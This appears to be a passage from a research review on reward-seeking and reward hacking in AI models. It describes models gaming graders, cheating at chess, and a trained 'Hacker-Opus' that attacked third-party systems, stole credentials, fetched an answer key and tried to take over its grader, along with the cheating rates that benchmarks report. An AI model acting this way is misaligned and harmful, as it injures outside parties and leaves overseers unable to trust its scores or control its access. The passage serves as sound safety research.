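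The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot complete the task without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less. A developer who saw the late version keep its promises under a grader that rewards honesty could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would also keep them under a grader that rewards completion.

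Two checks support the measure. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open-weight model to please the user, the grader or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap always favoured the authority that the copy had been trained to please. They also measured a version of the same model that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The grader gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned to exploit rewards less strongly.

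In terms of the diagrams, these models act as though they have an information link from Θ to their decisions. They choose actions based on their beliefs about the reward function, and the reward arrives through A_1 → S_2 → R_2. This is neither kind of tampering, because neither the feedback nor the grader changes. The result makes the standard agent of 2019 look less hypothetical, because it shows a trained network that treats the reward process as something to satisfy. But the result would look the same whether the agent takes the current grader as given or would change it if it could, and the 2019 remedies depend on that difference. Højmark and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

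They distinguish reward-seeking from exploiting flaws. A model may always skip difficult tests because that once worked, without having any concept of a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well because it believes good behaviour will earn a high score. Their main worry about corrections follows from this distinction. If developers penalize a bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model may learn only that the grader marks it down, and its aim may stay the same.

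Models also respond to changes in incentives after training ends. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a preliminary study from early 2026, had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer opponent, with the option to cheat. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and more as that alternative became less attractive. This cheating is gaming rather than tampering, because it changes the state of the game and not the reward function. But the models' response to incentives after training makes them more like the mouse than the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues' examples.

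### Models trained on flawed environments

Anthropic has studied what else a model learns when developers reward it for cheating. In a 2025 experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and then it also began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. This behavior appeared at about the point in training when the model was cheating successfully in more than 2 percent of episodes. Deception and sabotage did not increase in a comparison run that penalized cheating in the same environments.

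The main finding is that when training rewarded cheating, the model generalized to worse behaviour if the prompt had strictly forbidden cheating than if the prompt had allowed it. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules, while a model with permission learns only that particular cheat. Researchers call allowing the cheating in the prompt "inoculation prompting". It limits what the model learns from cheating, but it removes no path from the action to the reward, because the flaw that rewards cheating is still there.

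The largest study of this kind followed an actual incident. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. In the same month, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, described an Anthropic model the size of the company's Opus models that they had trained on 80 production environments with known flaws. They think a normal training run could plausibly produce a similar model if a company did not work hard to prevent and detect cheating.

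They call the result Hacker-Opus and tested it in simulations based on real incidents:

- The instructions said that it had access to the real internet and that no target outside the evaluation was in scope. It attacked infrastructure belonging to a third party even after describing it as real.
- In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials for the computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face, and attempted to take over the grader.
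- It found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. It went on to attack Hugging Face for the answer key after checking that the site appeared real.

The version of the model from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. Qi and colleagues therefore think rewarding models for cheating is a plausible risk factor in the recent incidents. Anthropic reviewed security incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It also reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

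Stealing the answer key and taking over the grader affect reward through different paths. The key informs a later answer, so its path is A_1 → S_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, and the reward function doesn't change. Stealing it is therefore reward gaming, though it also causes serious harm. Taking over the grader is reward-function tampering, through A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function in other tests.

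Current-reward-function optimization would therefore address only part of what Hacker-Opus did. An agent that scores its plans by the present grader gains nothing by taking over that grader, but it would still steal the answer key because the grader gives full marks for a copied answer. A direct learner would assign no value to a copied answer if its likelihood represented the user's wishes well enough, but nobody knows how to specify such a likelihood for a language model. Qi and colleagues did not test either design. They recommend searching training environments for flaws, monitoring transcripts and using inoculation prompting, and they expect cheating to become harder to remove as models improve.

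The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, but the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. It appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no harmful option that would score well.

A model could spend part of a conversation winning over a rater whose ratings will train a reward model next month, but the benefit would come in later episodes. A model that seeks reward only within the episode gains nothing from this, although it may still flatter a rater who scores the conversation at its end. The kind of reward-seeking observed in this model would therefore lead to influence along the short path, through the rater's immediate judgement, but not along the long path, where altered feedback brings more reward through a retrained reward function.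 Training can still complete the long path without any model planning for it, as with GPT-4o.

Hacker-Opus also bears on the dispute between Turner and Cohen and colleagues. The model learned through reinforcement learning to steal an answer key to get a score without doing the task, which looks like the behaviour Turner used to define a reward optimizer. But Qi and colleagues chose environments that they knew rewarded cheating, and aiming for a high score is not necessarily aiming for the reward signal itself. The published summary also gives no rates for these behaviours. The study makes it hard to maintain that reward-seeking needs a special planner, but it supports Turner's other claim, that what a model pursues depends on which computations its training reinforced.

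### How often current models exploit their scores

Published cheating rates for ordinary models come from evaluations, where no training reward depends on the outcome, so a model that cheats there is following a habit or a goal that it already has. In 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated system by a set route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited, and gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

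In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are blocked. This agrees with the results from chess and tic-tac-toe, and suggests that how often a given model cheats depends a good deal on how hard the tasks are.

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched a public tracker on 1 December that includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which a system exploits weaknesses in an objective or an evaluation to get a favourable result without completing the intended task. Initial reward-hacking rates for the best five models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent.

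The differences between developers are large. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these figures from the tracker:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Fakti.bg, the 0.8 percent covers 25 test scenarios. One scenario in which a model always cheats would add 4 points to its rate, so a single scenario could explain the gap between the top three models, but not the gap between them and the bottom two. The low rates show that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in scenarios like these.

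The benchmark measures gaming, which a model can do at a high rate without altering the code that scores it. A low rate is weak evidence about feedback tampering, which requires a person whose later judgements will train the reward function.
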